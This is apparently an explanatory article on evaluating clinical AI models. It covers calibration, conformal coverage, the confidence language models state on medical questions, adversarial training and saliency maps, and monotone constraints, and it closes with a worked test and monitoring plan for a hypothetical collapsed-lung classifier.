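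*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that when the AI was certain, it distinguished cancer from healthy tissue almost as well as two radiologists, which is what a referral system needs. But the researchers applied the method to old mammograms, and a difference of 0.1 per 1,000 amounts to about four cancers in the whole dataset. In a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal *Radiology*, Verboom says "We're not there yet" about sending women home without a radiologist seeing their mammograms, but describes it as a future possibility.

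### High confidence in unfamiliar cases

A model can be most confident where it has the least evidence. The logistic regression that gives a risk of 8 per cent at a lactate of 1.9 has a weight of 0.9 per millimole. If a nurse types 21 instead of 2.1, the total before conversion to a probability rises to −2.44 + 0.9 × 19.1 = 14.75, and the risk becomes more than 99.9999 per cent. The training records may contain no patient with a lactate near 21.

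Training several versions of this model would not expose the mistake. A version with a weight of 0.7 would still give more than 99.99 per cent, so their outputs would be almost identical. A distance score would flag the reading at once, which is the best argument for the remedy that Rojat and colleagues suggest. However, the score works only if the unusual feature appears in the inputs, and it is weak against deliberate attacks like those of Finlayson and colleagues, because an attacker can keep the changes small.

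### Loss of calibration at a new hospital

A model's calibration depends on which patients it is used on. Suppose 5 per cent of pneumonia patients at the first hospital need intensive care, compared with 10 per cent at a second hospital that takes sicker people. Suppose also that patients who deteriorate have the same distribution of readings at both hospitals, as do patients who recover. The model ranks patients equally well in both places, so its AUC doesn't change. But the odds of deterioration for any set of readings are (10/90)/(5/95) = 2.1 times as high at the second hospital, so a patient whose screen shows 24 per cent has a true risk of 40 per cent there.

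Riley and colleagues give a real example, in which researchers tested a model of breast cancer recurrence on new patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent, the actual risk was probably between 25 and 45 per cent. Among those with a predicted risk of 80 per cent, it was probably between 78 and 100 per cent, which is compatible with the prediction.

Moving a model to a new setting doesn't always harm its calibration this much. The five GUSTO-I models only slightly underestimated the average risk outside the United States. That test was fairly easy, however, because all the patients were in one trial that used the same definitions throughout. Hospitals can often repair calibration by adjusting the model to local outcomes, but they have to collect data on those outcomes first.

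### Coverage on average but not for everyone

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee also fails if new patients differ from the calibration patients. Even when they don't differ, coverage can be much lower for some groups than it is overall. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have ordinary pneumonia and 100 take immune-suppressing drugs. If the prediction sets include the correct diagnosis for 92 per cent of the first group and 72 per cent of the second, overall coverage is (828 + 72)/1,000 = 90 per cent. This meets the hospital's 90 per cent target, but the sets omit the correct diagnosis for 28 per cent of the patients on these drugs.

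Calibrating each group separately would fix this if there were enough patients. With only five calibration patients in the smaller group, the rule requires the sixth-ranked score (6 × 0.9 = 5.4, rounded up). There are only five scores, so the software would have to list every possible diagnosis. A group needs at least nine calibration patients before a 90 per cent set can exclude any diagnosis, and many more before the set becomes reliable. The developers must also know which groups to check.

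### Models that share an error

Agreement among models is good evidence only if they would not all make the same mistake. Suppose five networks each misread 10 per cent of X-rays. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together on one X-ray in 100,000. But if they learned from the same mislabelled images, and those labels cause 4 of the 10 percentage points of error, all five will agree on the wrong answer for at least 4 per cent of X-rays, or 4,000 in 100,000.

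The chest X-ray networks of Lockfisch and colleagues often made the same errors, and models trained on the pneumonia records would also share errors because of the asthma pattern. Training more models on the same data makes their agreement look more impressive but can't reveal flaws in the data.

### Confidence stated by language models

A language model's answer can include a statement of confidence, such as "I am 90 per cent sure". Two common alternatives are to read the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, and to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of medical applications, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration, which is how closely confidence scores match the proportion of answers that are correct.

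Older models' confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) rephrased each of 655 medical licensing exam questions twice and put all 1,965 versions to 12 models. Average confidence was 76.1 per cent for right answers and 74.4 per cent for wrong ones. No model had a gap of more than 6 percentage points, and Qwen2-7B's average confidence was slightly higher for wrong answers. Omar and colleagues also warn that combining models that are miscalibrated in the same way may make the problem worse.

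Their results show that confidence scores can mislead even when a model is not overconfident. GPT-4o was right 74 per cent of the time but had an average confidence of 63 per cent, so it was underconfident. A simple correction could raise its average confidence, but right and wrong answers would still have nearly the same scores.

Newer models are better calibrated on examination questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

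| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but had a larger expected calibration error (ECE) because it was overconfident. The specialty affected ECE more than the choice of model did. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The smaller figure may be partly noise. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 90 per cent confidence to all 100 questions in a specialty, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.024. Chance is less likely to explain the larger figure, and a doctor who saw only an overall ECE would not know that calibration was worse in that specialty.

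A model that is well calibrated on complete questions may not remain so when information is missing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 questions from the collection that Boie and colleagues used. GPT-5 was right 82.8 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 80.9 per cent, and its ECE was 0.040. Adding a warning that the information might be insufficient barely changed this confidence. The researchers then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option for only 19 per cent of questions, and GPT-4o, which did best, for 38 per cent.

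GPT-5's confidence did fall to 69 per cent, and it gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 19 per cent of questions, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4o. So its score gave some warning even when its answer did not. The test is also slightly unfair, because the questions still described the patient fully and the list of options left out the right answer. "None of these" would have been a more accurate option than "insufficient information".

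A model's confidence in a diagnosis from an image appears to be less useful. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, gave three inexpensive vision-language models photographs from 318 cases that three dermatologists had also assessed. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview rated its confidence in a diagnosis five out of five, at least one dermatologist had listed that diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 47 per cent.

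Each model's confidence in its first choice also hardly varied, averaging 4.1 to 4.2 out of five with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. It correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' confidence (0.05 to 0.18). A clinic that referred only low-confidence cases would therefore miss many that dermatologists found hard. Dolphin and Knowles conclude that clinics shouldn't rely on these models' confidence to decide which cases to refer. They didn't test the same companies' more expensive models, and dermatologists often disagreed with one another about the cases.

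Stronger models do better in some comparisons. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) scores how well vision-language models distribute their confidence over a list of possible diagnoses. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.53 and 0.50. Several open models and models adapted to medicine had negative scores, so medical training doesn't guarantee sensible confidence. On the general questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was only slightly more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5 (76.0 against 74.5 per cent), but its ECE was about half as large (0.069 against 0.141).

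Alternatives to asking a model how confident it is also have limits. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the probability of the answer had a lower Brier score than stated confidence for every model tested, but the improvement was small for GPT-4o (0.09 versus 0.10). Some companies also don't give users these probabilities, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not obtain them for GPT-5.

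A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, just as separately trained networks can agree on an error. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by the agreement among a model's repeated answers, using questions designed to make routine reasoning fail. Even the best models tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had low accuracy and were overconfident.

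Developers can also train a model to match its stated confidence to its accuracy. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) compared a staged training method with a simpler one that produced the same kind of output, testing each five times on 50 cases. High-confidence wrong answers made up 17.4 per cent of all answers with the simpler method and 3.1 per cent with the staged one. Of the staged model's high-confidence answers, 82.2 per cent were right. These figures imply that it expressed high confidence in only about one answer in six, so part of the improvement may have come from doing so rarely.

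## Does improving one property improve the others?

The model described earlier, which gives every patient the same risk, is readable and stable, and changing a patient's data cannot change its prediction. It can also do well on confidence. About 7 per cent of the heart attack patients in GUSTO-I died within 30 days, so giving each of them a 7 per cent risk of death would be calibrated on average. The uncertainty would also be small, because new samples of the same size would nearly always put the figure between 6.7 and 7.2 per cent. But the model's c-statistic would be 0.5, the same as guessing, and at any treatment threshold above 7 per cent nobody would be treated.

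Developers can pull every prediction halfway towards 7 per cent, so that 24 per cent becomes 15.5. Measurement errors and tampering then change the prediction by half as much. The c-statistic stays the same because the order of the patients doesn't change. But if the original probabilities were right, this adjustment makes them wrong. Anyone who reports a gain in stability or robustness should therefore also report how accuracy and calibration changed.

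### Adversarial training and clearer heatmaps

Robustness and interpretability are the best-known pair of properties that can improve together. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues described more readable heatmaps as an "unexpected benefit" of adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it. Etmann and colleagues reported a similar link that year, according to Najafi and colleagues.

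*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to *ε*, the worst loss is approximately

*L*(*x*) + *ε* Σ |∂*L*/∂*xᵢ*|,

because the attacker moves each pixel in whichever direction increases the loss. Adversarial training therefore penalises the sum of the slopes' sizes, and penalties of this form tend to push many slopes to nearly zero. The simplest heatmaps display these slopes. For the X-ray model with 50,000 small weights, such a map would be speckled all over, while the robust version would highlight only 100 pixels.

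A sparsity penalty makes a map easier to read, but it doesn't favour pixels that show disease. A bright scanner label in the corner of the image could also remain in the map.

Najafi and colleagues checked whether the maps highlighted the fractures. Two orthopaedic surgeons marked the fractures on 69 X-rays, and the researchers calculated what share of the marked points fell within the highest-valued 15 per cent of each map's pixels. A random map would cover about 15 per cent of the marked points.

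| Network | Accuracy under attack | Fracture points covered, gradient map | Fracture points covered, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 87.0% | 62.7% | 57.4% |
| Swin | 82.2% | 59.1% | 53.3% |
| NIG | 79.5% | 48.0% | 45.7% |
| Revisiting | 78.9% | 60.9% | 52.4% |
| Light | 69.4% | 40.5% | 24.8% |
| Standard | 0% | 25.8% | 10.6% |

Every robust network did better than the standard one, but more robust networks did not always do better than less robust ones. "Revisiting" covered more fracture points than the slightly more robust NIG. With a third method, DeepLIFT, Swin's coverage was only 35.1 per cent. The networks also differ in design, so robustness may not explain the whole gap.

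*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* compared adversarially trained networks with standard ones. Six radiologists rated the networks' heatmaps for X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and found those from the adversarially trained networks significantly more interpretable. These networks were as accurate as the standard ones when they had enough training data and processed altered and unaltered images along partly separate paths during training.

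Simpler networks may get some of the same benefit without adversarial training. In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, the least complex network was the most robust on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans. Its heatmaps concentrated on the relevant regions and changed little under attack, although the evidence for this was visual inspection of examples.

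Outside medicine, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) found that adversarial training improved some properties and worsened others. On small pictures of clothing, it raised accuracy under attack from 9.5 to 67.7 per cent but lowered ordinary accuracy from 89.9 to 79.9 per cent. The heatmaps became sparser and changed less when the researchers added noise to the images. However, on all three datasets, the heatmaps changed more relative to the change in the network's output scores. On the clothing pictures, this measure rose from 11.0 to 13.1, where lower is better.

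Part of that increase may come from the measure itself, which divides the change in the heatmap by the change in the output. Adversarial training reduces the change in the output, so the ratio can rise even when the heatmap is no less steady than before. Smoothing the signals inside the network lowered the ratio to 11.8.

A more serious doubt is whether better-looking maps are more faithful to the classifier. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tested a method called PACE, which combines a classifier's heatmap with a separate measure of how abnormal each part of the image looks. By a lenient measure of overlap, its maps agreed better with radiologists' boxes, but for all three network designs tested, they agreed less with the classifier's behaviour when the researchers covered parts of the image. Unlike PACE, adversarial training changes the network, so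 its clearer maps could reflect better reasoning, but overlap with a surgeon's marks can't establish that.

*Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis* tested explanations against a firmer standard than expert opinion. The study simulated gene data with 65 known key genes and counted how many of them six explanation methods found, with and without adversarial training. It concluded that adversarial training helped. However, these were the genes that mattered in the simulation, and a network might have used others.

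### Robustness, stability and calibration

Robust networks are not reliably better calibrated. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues compared 326 networks that classify everyday photographs and found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error. They also compared 11 adversarially trained networks with their standard counterparts. With adversarial training, the share of correct answers that survived an attack rose from 12 to 52 per cent, while accuracy fell from 82 to 74 per cent. Calibration error rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

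Whether adversarial training improves calibration can depend on the images tested. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), a standard network had an expected calibration error of 2.9 per cent on clean images and 16.6 per cent on corrupted ones. Three kinds of adversarial training raised the error on clean images to between 3.7 and 4.0 per cent, but lowered it on corrupted images to between 9.9 and 10.8 per cent. A hospital with many poor scans might accept this trade-off.

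*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) helps to reconcile these findings by showing that adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident than ordinary versions of the same networks, but not always better calibrated, especially on clean images. Lowering confidence improves calibration only until confidence matches accuracy. If a network is right 74 per cent of the time and its average confidence falls from 85 to 60 per cent, it goes from overconfident to underconfident, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 11 points to 14.

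Bad calibration can also make a network look robust when it isn't. Many attacks use the slope of the loss to decide how to change each input. Suppose a model's score for the correct answer is 3 and its score for the only alternative is 0, which gives the correct answer a probability of 95 per cent. Multiplying both scores by 20 doesn't change the diagnosis for any input, including inputs altered by an attack. But the probability is now so close to 1 that software rounds it to exactly 1 and calculates a slope of zero, which gives the attack no direction to follow. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that recalibrating overconfident models was enough to expose much of their apparent robustness as false. Testers should therefore correct extreme confidence before they attack a model.

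An attack can also change a network's confidence without changing its answer. If an altered scan lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia from 95 to 55 per cent, the label stays the same, but a system that refers uncertain cases would handle the case differently. *CalCErt* (2026) describes a method for calculating limits on how much such changes can worsen calibration, and reports tests on 11 medical image tasks.

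Robustness to attack can also rise while stability under ordinary image faults falls. Hesse and colleagues found that a longer training recipe, called A1, raised the share of correct answers that survived an attack from 12 to 47 per cent, but cut the share that survived ordinary corruptions, such as file compression, from 50 to 6 per cent. That drop is surprisingly large and needs checking by other researchers. Across all 326 networks, robustness and stability were not significantly correlated.

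### Interpretable designs and stability

Some interpretable designs make a network worse in other respects. Hesse and colleagues compared 12 standard networks with versions that used the B-cos transform, which makes a network easier to interpret by encouraging its weights to align with the input. Accuracy fell only from 77 to 75 per cent, but the share of correct answers that stayed correct under ordinary corruptions of the input fell from 58 to 26 per cent, and calibration error more than tripled.

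For models built on patient records, developers often limit the number of inputs or require monotone effects, meaning that a worse value can never lower the predicted risk. Either constraint makes a model easier to explain, but neither guarantees stability. The decision tree with one split at a lactate of 2.0 uses a single input, and its risk never falls as lactate rises. Yet a tiny measurement error can move its prediction by 23 points.

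Monotone constraints are better at correcting the direction of an effect. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, used records of 435 bladder cancer patients from a British trial to predict whether the cancer would return. It returned in 45 per cent of patients with the earliest tumour stage, Ta, but in only 28 per cent of those with the more advanced stage T1. This is probably because the more advanced cancers were treated more intensively, much as more intensive treatment explained the asthma effect in the pneumonia data.

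The researchers changed one input at a time to the next-worse value and checked whether the predicted risk fell. In a set of boosted trees without constraints, a worse tumour stage lowered the predicted risk in 74 per cent of these tests, once by 21.8 percentage points. Constraints on seven inputs eliminated these reversals by design. The AUC was 0.723 with the constraints and 0.718 without them, a difference well within what chance could produce.

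Calibration had not revealed the problem. Abbas and colleagues say that SHAP did not either, but this is true only of the usual plots, which rank inputs by importance and left tumour stage out of the top ten. The SHAP scores for stage had the wrong sign in 95 per cent of cases, which anyone who checked them would have noticed. Logistic regression had the same fault. Its weight for carcinoma in situ, another marker of more serious disease, was negative in all 50 training runs, but a reader would have to check the weight to notice.

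The constraints also lowered tumour stage to 17th of 18 inputs in importance. The model relied on other inputs instead of learning that advanced tumours are dangerous, and some of those inputs may reflect the same treatment decisions.

Constraints could reduce predictive multiplicity by ruling out some of the equally accurate models. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), Vallon, Overman and colleagues trained a neural network and a set of boosted trees on the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients. The two models learned very different relationships between cancer stage and survival, and both sometimes predicted better survival at a worse stage. Adding constraints based on a survey of clinicians did not reduce performance. In intensive care, a constraint in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) stopped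 a points score from giving patients in the deepest coma a lower risk of death than patients in a lighter one.

*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) provides better evidence on stability, using decision trees trained to be stable. In six health care applications, stability improved by 38 per cent on average and predictive power fell by 4.6 per cent. Stability was measured by the distance between trees, so the gain is in the consistency of the rules a doctor would read, though two trees with different rules can still give most patients similar risks.

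### A mental health model with three aims

In *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction*, Kelly, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tried to achieve interpretability, confidence and robustness in one system that recommends treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The data came from 1,068 patients of a Danish online service and included 91 inputs, mostly answers to standard questionnaires.

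Psychologists normally add up a patient's answers to get a score for each questionnaire. The model also adds up the answers, but gives each one a learned weight. It then combines these scores with facts such as earlier diagnoses to produce a probability for each treatment. A psychologist can see which questionnaire raised the probability of panic disorder, and then which questions raised that score.

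For confidence and robustness, the researchers used Monte Carlo dropout, running the model many times with random connections switched off. The screen shows the resulting spread of probabilities for each treatment. For one patient, panic disorder came out ahead, matching the treatment the clinic had chosen, but its spread overlapped with that of depression, so the psychologist would know to consider both.

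On 267 patients held back for testing, the model's balanced accuracy was 79 per cent, which is the average share of correct recommendations across the four treatments. A recommendation counted as correct if it agreed with the clinic's psychologists, who had seen the same questionnaires, so the figure doesn't measure whether the treatment worked.

The evidence for the three properties is uneven. The model's structure is readable, but Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that it meets clinicians' needs. They display the model's uncertainty but don't report whether its probabilities are calibrated, or whether the spreads were wider for the 60 wrong recommendations than for the 207 right ones. They perturbed the model by switching off connections but didn't alter patients' answers, so the results don't establish stability under input errors or robustness to tampering.

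Kelly and colleagues trained the model 30 times and found that making explanations simpler could make them less stable. Their penalty pushed unimportant weights to zero, so six factors carried 80 per cent of the weight for each treatment, compared with up to 11 under a gentler penalty with similar accuracy. But when two inputs carry much the same information, the stricter penalty may keep either one. The strongest factor in favour of depression was the depression questionnaire in 21 runs and an earlier diagnosis of depression in the other nine. Kelly and colleagues warn that such changes after retraining could confuse clinicians.

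### Two claims from the surveys

Representing both confidence and robustness with one spread of probabilities makes sense if the two are closely related, as the early surveys suggested. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call confidence a generalisation of robustness and stability. Taken literally, this means a model with good confidence scores must also be stable and robust.

The one-split tree shows that a calibrated model can be unstable. Suppose that exactly 8 per cent of patients with a measured lactate of 2.0 or less need intensive care, and exactly 31 per cent of the others do. The tree is then perfectly calibrated, but a patient's predicted risk still jumps by 23 percentage points between readings of 1.99 and 2.01. Calibration doesn't reveal this jump because it averages over everyone in each group, including patients whom a measurement error put on the wrong side of the split. A stable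 model can also be badly calibrated. A model that gave every heart attack patient a 50 per cent risk of death would be stable and robust to any change in its inputs, but it would overstate the average risk sevenfold.

Some evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that a confidence score should be lower when a small change would overturn the answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks' predictions tended to be worse calibrated for inputs that were easy to attack. Training networks to be less certain about those inputs improved calibration, even under distribution shift. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) applies a similar idea to outlining diseased tissue. Its method searches for pixels whose labels are easy to overturn and marks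 them as uncertain. It outperformed other ways of estimating uncertainty on two public datasets.

Fragility is still only one reason to doubt a prediction. The mistyped lactate of 21 described earlier led the model to predict a risk of almost 100 per cent. That prediction is wrong, even though the model is confident in it and no small change to the lactate reading would alter it.

Rojat and colleagues make the second claim, that a model with high confidence scores should be reproducible. Repeated runs test this only if each run includes retraining the model. The claim is false if each retraining uses a new sample of patients.

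A model could predict a patient's outcome by copying that of the most similar past patient, always with 100 per cent confidence. Two versions of this model, trained on separate samples, would match the woman with pneumonia to different past patients. If 24 per cent of patients in her group need intensive care, the chance that the two versions disagree about her is 2 × 0.24 × 0.76, or 36 per cent, even though both are completely confident.

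The claim holds when the confidence score measures agreement between runs. With Monte Carlo dropout, a narrow spread means that repeated runs gave similar results, so high confidence and reproducibility are the same by definition. This does not show that the result is correct, since the model that gives everyone 7 per cent is also reproducible.

### Explanation and uncertainty as one task

Salvi, Seoni and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability and uncertainty*, argue that explaining a prediction and estimating its uncertainty are "two sides of the same coin". A heatmap looks precise even when a slightly different image would have produced a different heatmap, so users may trust it too much. An uncertainty score usually doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. They therefore propose measuring the uncertainty of the explanation itself, and suggest that a system might decline to predict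 when its heatmaps are not repeatable, regardless of its confidence score.

The first example is a network that detects coronary artery disease from heart tracings with 99.6 per cent accuracy. The researchers added four kinds of noise to the tracings and measured how consistently the explanation highlighted the same places.

| Noise | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.98 | 0.87 |
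| Power-line interference | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Patient movement | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Electrode movement | 0.83 | 0.48 |

In the second example, a network classified brain scans as showing one of three kinds of tumour or no tumour. The researchers ran it 20 times per scan with Monte Carlo dropout and compared the resulting heatmaps with the ordinary heatmap. The average correlation between them was 0.76 for correct predictions and 0.54 for wrong ones. Some wrong predictions had high probabilities, so checking the correlation might have caught errors that checking the probability alone would miss.

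These differences are large, but they don't show how much the heatmaps add to the ordinary confidence score, because Salvi and colleagues did not report how well that score separated right from wrong predictions in the same data. When errors are rare, a check can also flag many correct predictions for each error it finds. If a check on the heart tracings caught three of the four errors in every 1,000 predictions and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the correct ones, doctors would review about 53 tracings to find three errors.

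Part of the case for treating explanation and confidence separately comes from a larger test, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026). The researchers trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested each on 303,768 decisions from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the networks' reported findings were false alarms. The researchers examined whether a heatmap concentrated on the chest indicated that a reported finding was real.

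In one of the networks, heatmap concentration was no better than chance at separating real findings from false alarms at the training hospital (AUC 0.48), while the network's confidence had an AUC of 0.65. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector built from confidence scores at the training hospital never raised the AUC for reported findings by more than 0.005 at any site, and in Hanoi it lowered the AUC by 0.023 for the same network. At the training hospital, findings with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be errors, after accounting for confidence. In Hanoi they were less likely to be errors, so the heatmap measure shifted the detector's predictions in the wrong direction.

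Chapagai and colleagues explain that a plausible heatmap offers little reassurance because the strong evidence for disease behind a confident false alarm usually lies in the chest, as it does for a real finding. For one of their networks, the values in the full heatmap add up to the output score, apart from a constant. The map therefore shows evidence already counted in the score and doesn't provide an independent check.

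This doesn't refute Salvi and colleagues, who measured whether a heatmap kept highlighting the same region. Chapagai and colleagues measured which region it highlighted. Repeatability might still improve on confidence, and running the same comparison at several hospitals would test this.

The two also differ in principle, so they should not be merged. Salvi and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that was more likely to call a mole malignant if the photograph included a ruler. A heatmap that highlighted the ruler every time would be perfectly repeatable, and useful too, because a dermatologist could see the mistake. Salvi and colleagues accept that a model can consistently find the same region and misinterpret it. A correct explanation can also change while the prediction stays the same. In the small decision tree described earlier, the correct explanation switches from breathing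 rate to age as lactate passes 2.0, while the risk stays at 24 per cent. A system that withheld predictions with changeable explanations would withhold that one, even if 24 per cent was right.

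## How are the four properties tested before and after clinical use begins?

No single test covers all four properties, and some tests are only possible once a hospital is using the software. In a hypothetical example, a company sells a classifier for collapsed lungs, a condition in which air leaks into the space around a lung. The software estimates the probability that each chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung, flags suspicious ones for a radiologist to read first, and draws a heatmap over the image. If an X-ray looks too unlike the training images, the software returns "not assessed" instead. The hospital that wants to buy it takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week, about 20 of which show a collapsed lung.

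### A test plan for one device

In the plan below, external validation means testing the classifier on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data. Silent running means letting it process live X-rays while hiding its output from staff. The company and the limits in the last column are fictional.

| Stage | Property | Data or perturbation | What the team measures | What stops the device |
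|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Interpretability | Outputs for 40 test X-rays, shown to ten radiologists | Share of questions about the probability and heatmap that they answer correctly | Below 90% |
| Development | Stability | Pairs of X-rays of one patient, taken minutes apart; retraining with 20 random seeds | Share of patients with a collapsed lung whose flag changes | Above 5% |
| Development | Explanation stability | The same pairs, where the probability barely changes | Overlap between the two heatmaps | Average below 0.7 |
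| Development | Robustness (narrow sense) | The worst change that a search finds within 4 of 255 brightness levels | Accuracy under attack | Below 80% |
| External validation | Robustness (wider sense) | X-rays from three new hospitals | Sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs that the software flags | Lower end of the 95% range below 85% at any hospital |
| Silent running | Confidence | Eight weeks of live X-rays | Confirmed cases, compared with the sum of the probabilities | A gap too large for chance |
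| Monitoring | Robustness (wider sense) and confidence | Every X-ray after launch | Missed cases, number of flags, calibration | 14 or more misses among 80 cases |

A project can continue after a failed test. If the heatmaps are unstable, the company can sell the classifier without them. If the network is easy to attack, the hospital can protect the image files with hashes.

The stability limit applies only to patients who have a collapsed lung, because a low rate of disagreement across all patients can hide a high rate among them. Suppose the flag differs between the two images for 1 per cent of all patients, or ten a week. If all ten are among the 20 patients with a collapsed lung, the flag differs for half of that group, making it about as repeatable as a coin toss.

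External validation needs enough cases to show whether the software passes. If it flags 180 of 200 collapsed lungs, its sensitivity is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 86 to 94 per cent, and it passes. If it flags 45 of 50, its sensitivity is the same, but the interval is about 82 to 98 per cent and it fails. In that case, the company may only need to test the software on more X-rays rather than improve the network.

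A high overall detection rate can also hide poor results for some patients. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on X-rays. Suppose 120 of the 200 X-rays show a drain. The software flags 118 of those, but only 62 (78 per cent) of the 80 without a drain. It has probably learned to recognise the drain, much as the pneumonia models learned how hospitals treated asthma. A flag is of little use for a patient whom doctors have already treated, so the company should apply the 85 per cent limit to the X-rays without a drain, and the device fails that test.

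In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) set out what developers can build and check before any clinical evaluation, including tests on subgroups like this one. They organise the work under two principles. Transparent Design covers what drove one patient's result and how the system works as a whole. Operable Design covers calibration, uncertainty and robustness, by which they mean coping with missing data, different groups of patients, and changes over time or between institutions. To test how a system copes with these changes, they suggest training on older records and testing on recent ones, or training at one institution and testing at another.

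Bakumenko and colleagues treat robustness and explainability as separate work but want teams to prepare them together, partly because clinicians tend to see a certainty score as a kind of explanation. FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for medical AI, also lists the two separately among its six principles (the others are fairness, universality, traceability and usability). It has no separate principle for stability or confidence.

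*Before the Clinic*, by Bakumenko and colleagues, does not cover two rows of the table. It discusses stability only for explanations, and its discussion of robustness does not include deliberate attacks on predictions.

### Silent running and monitoring

Stored X-ray collections are often cleaner than the images a hospital takes each day. If the software returned "not assessed" for 2 per cent of the stored images but does so for 15 per cent of the live ones, the hospital should find out which live images are affected. They may come from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to leave their beds. In that case, the software would be failing to assess the sickest patients.

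Silent running also tests calibration on the hospital's current patients. If the predicted probabilities for the 8,000 X-rays taken over eight weeks add up to 160, the hospital should expect about 160 confirmed cases, and chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 25. A count of 240 means the probabilities are too low for this hospital. The company can adjust them to local outcomes, but it then needs new X-rays to check the adjustment.

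Hiding the output matters because a device can change the outcomes used to judge it. A radiologist who sees a flag may look harder and find a small collapse that would otherwise have gone unreported. The problem is worse for models that predict events. If a risk model warns of sepsis and early antibiotics prevent it, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. Silent running avoids this, but if the software is good, some of the 160 patients wait longer for treatment than they would with the flags switched on. Silent running also can't show whether the flags help radiologists. Testing that requires trials with doctors.

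After launch, the hospital has to notice when the software gets worse. Bakumenko and colleagues leave monitoring outside their principles because it happens after deployment, but they advise developers to prepare for it. The system should record its inputs, predictions and patient outcomes, track accuracy and calibration, and detect when new data begin to differ from the training data.

Missed cases accumulate slowly. At 20 collapsed lungs a week, the hospital sees 80 in four weeks, and software with a sensitivity of 90 per cent misses about eight of them. If the hospital sets a threshold of 14 misses in four weeks for investigating, it has a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm in any such period. If sensitivity has fallen to 80 per cent, the software misses about 16, and the hospital has a 75 per cent chance of noticing within four weeks. With a lower threshold, the hospital would notice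 the fall sooner but have more false alarms.

The number of flags gives a faster signal. Suppose the software normally flags 50 X-rays a week, and a new scanner raises this to 80. One week is enough to rule out chance, since the weekly count normally varies by about seven. But the count can't show whether the scanner or the patients changed, and it can stay the same if false alarms and misses both rise, so the hospital needs both checks.

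### Testing the heatmap

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Four of its researchers, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, proposed four criteria for judging the explanations that come with such devices:

1. Consistency is their name for explanation stability.
2. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what experts regard as the correct evidence, such as the position of a tumour.
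3. Fidelity is their name for faithfulness.
4. Usefulness is whether an explanation helps a clinician do the task better or faster.

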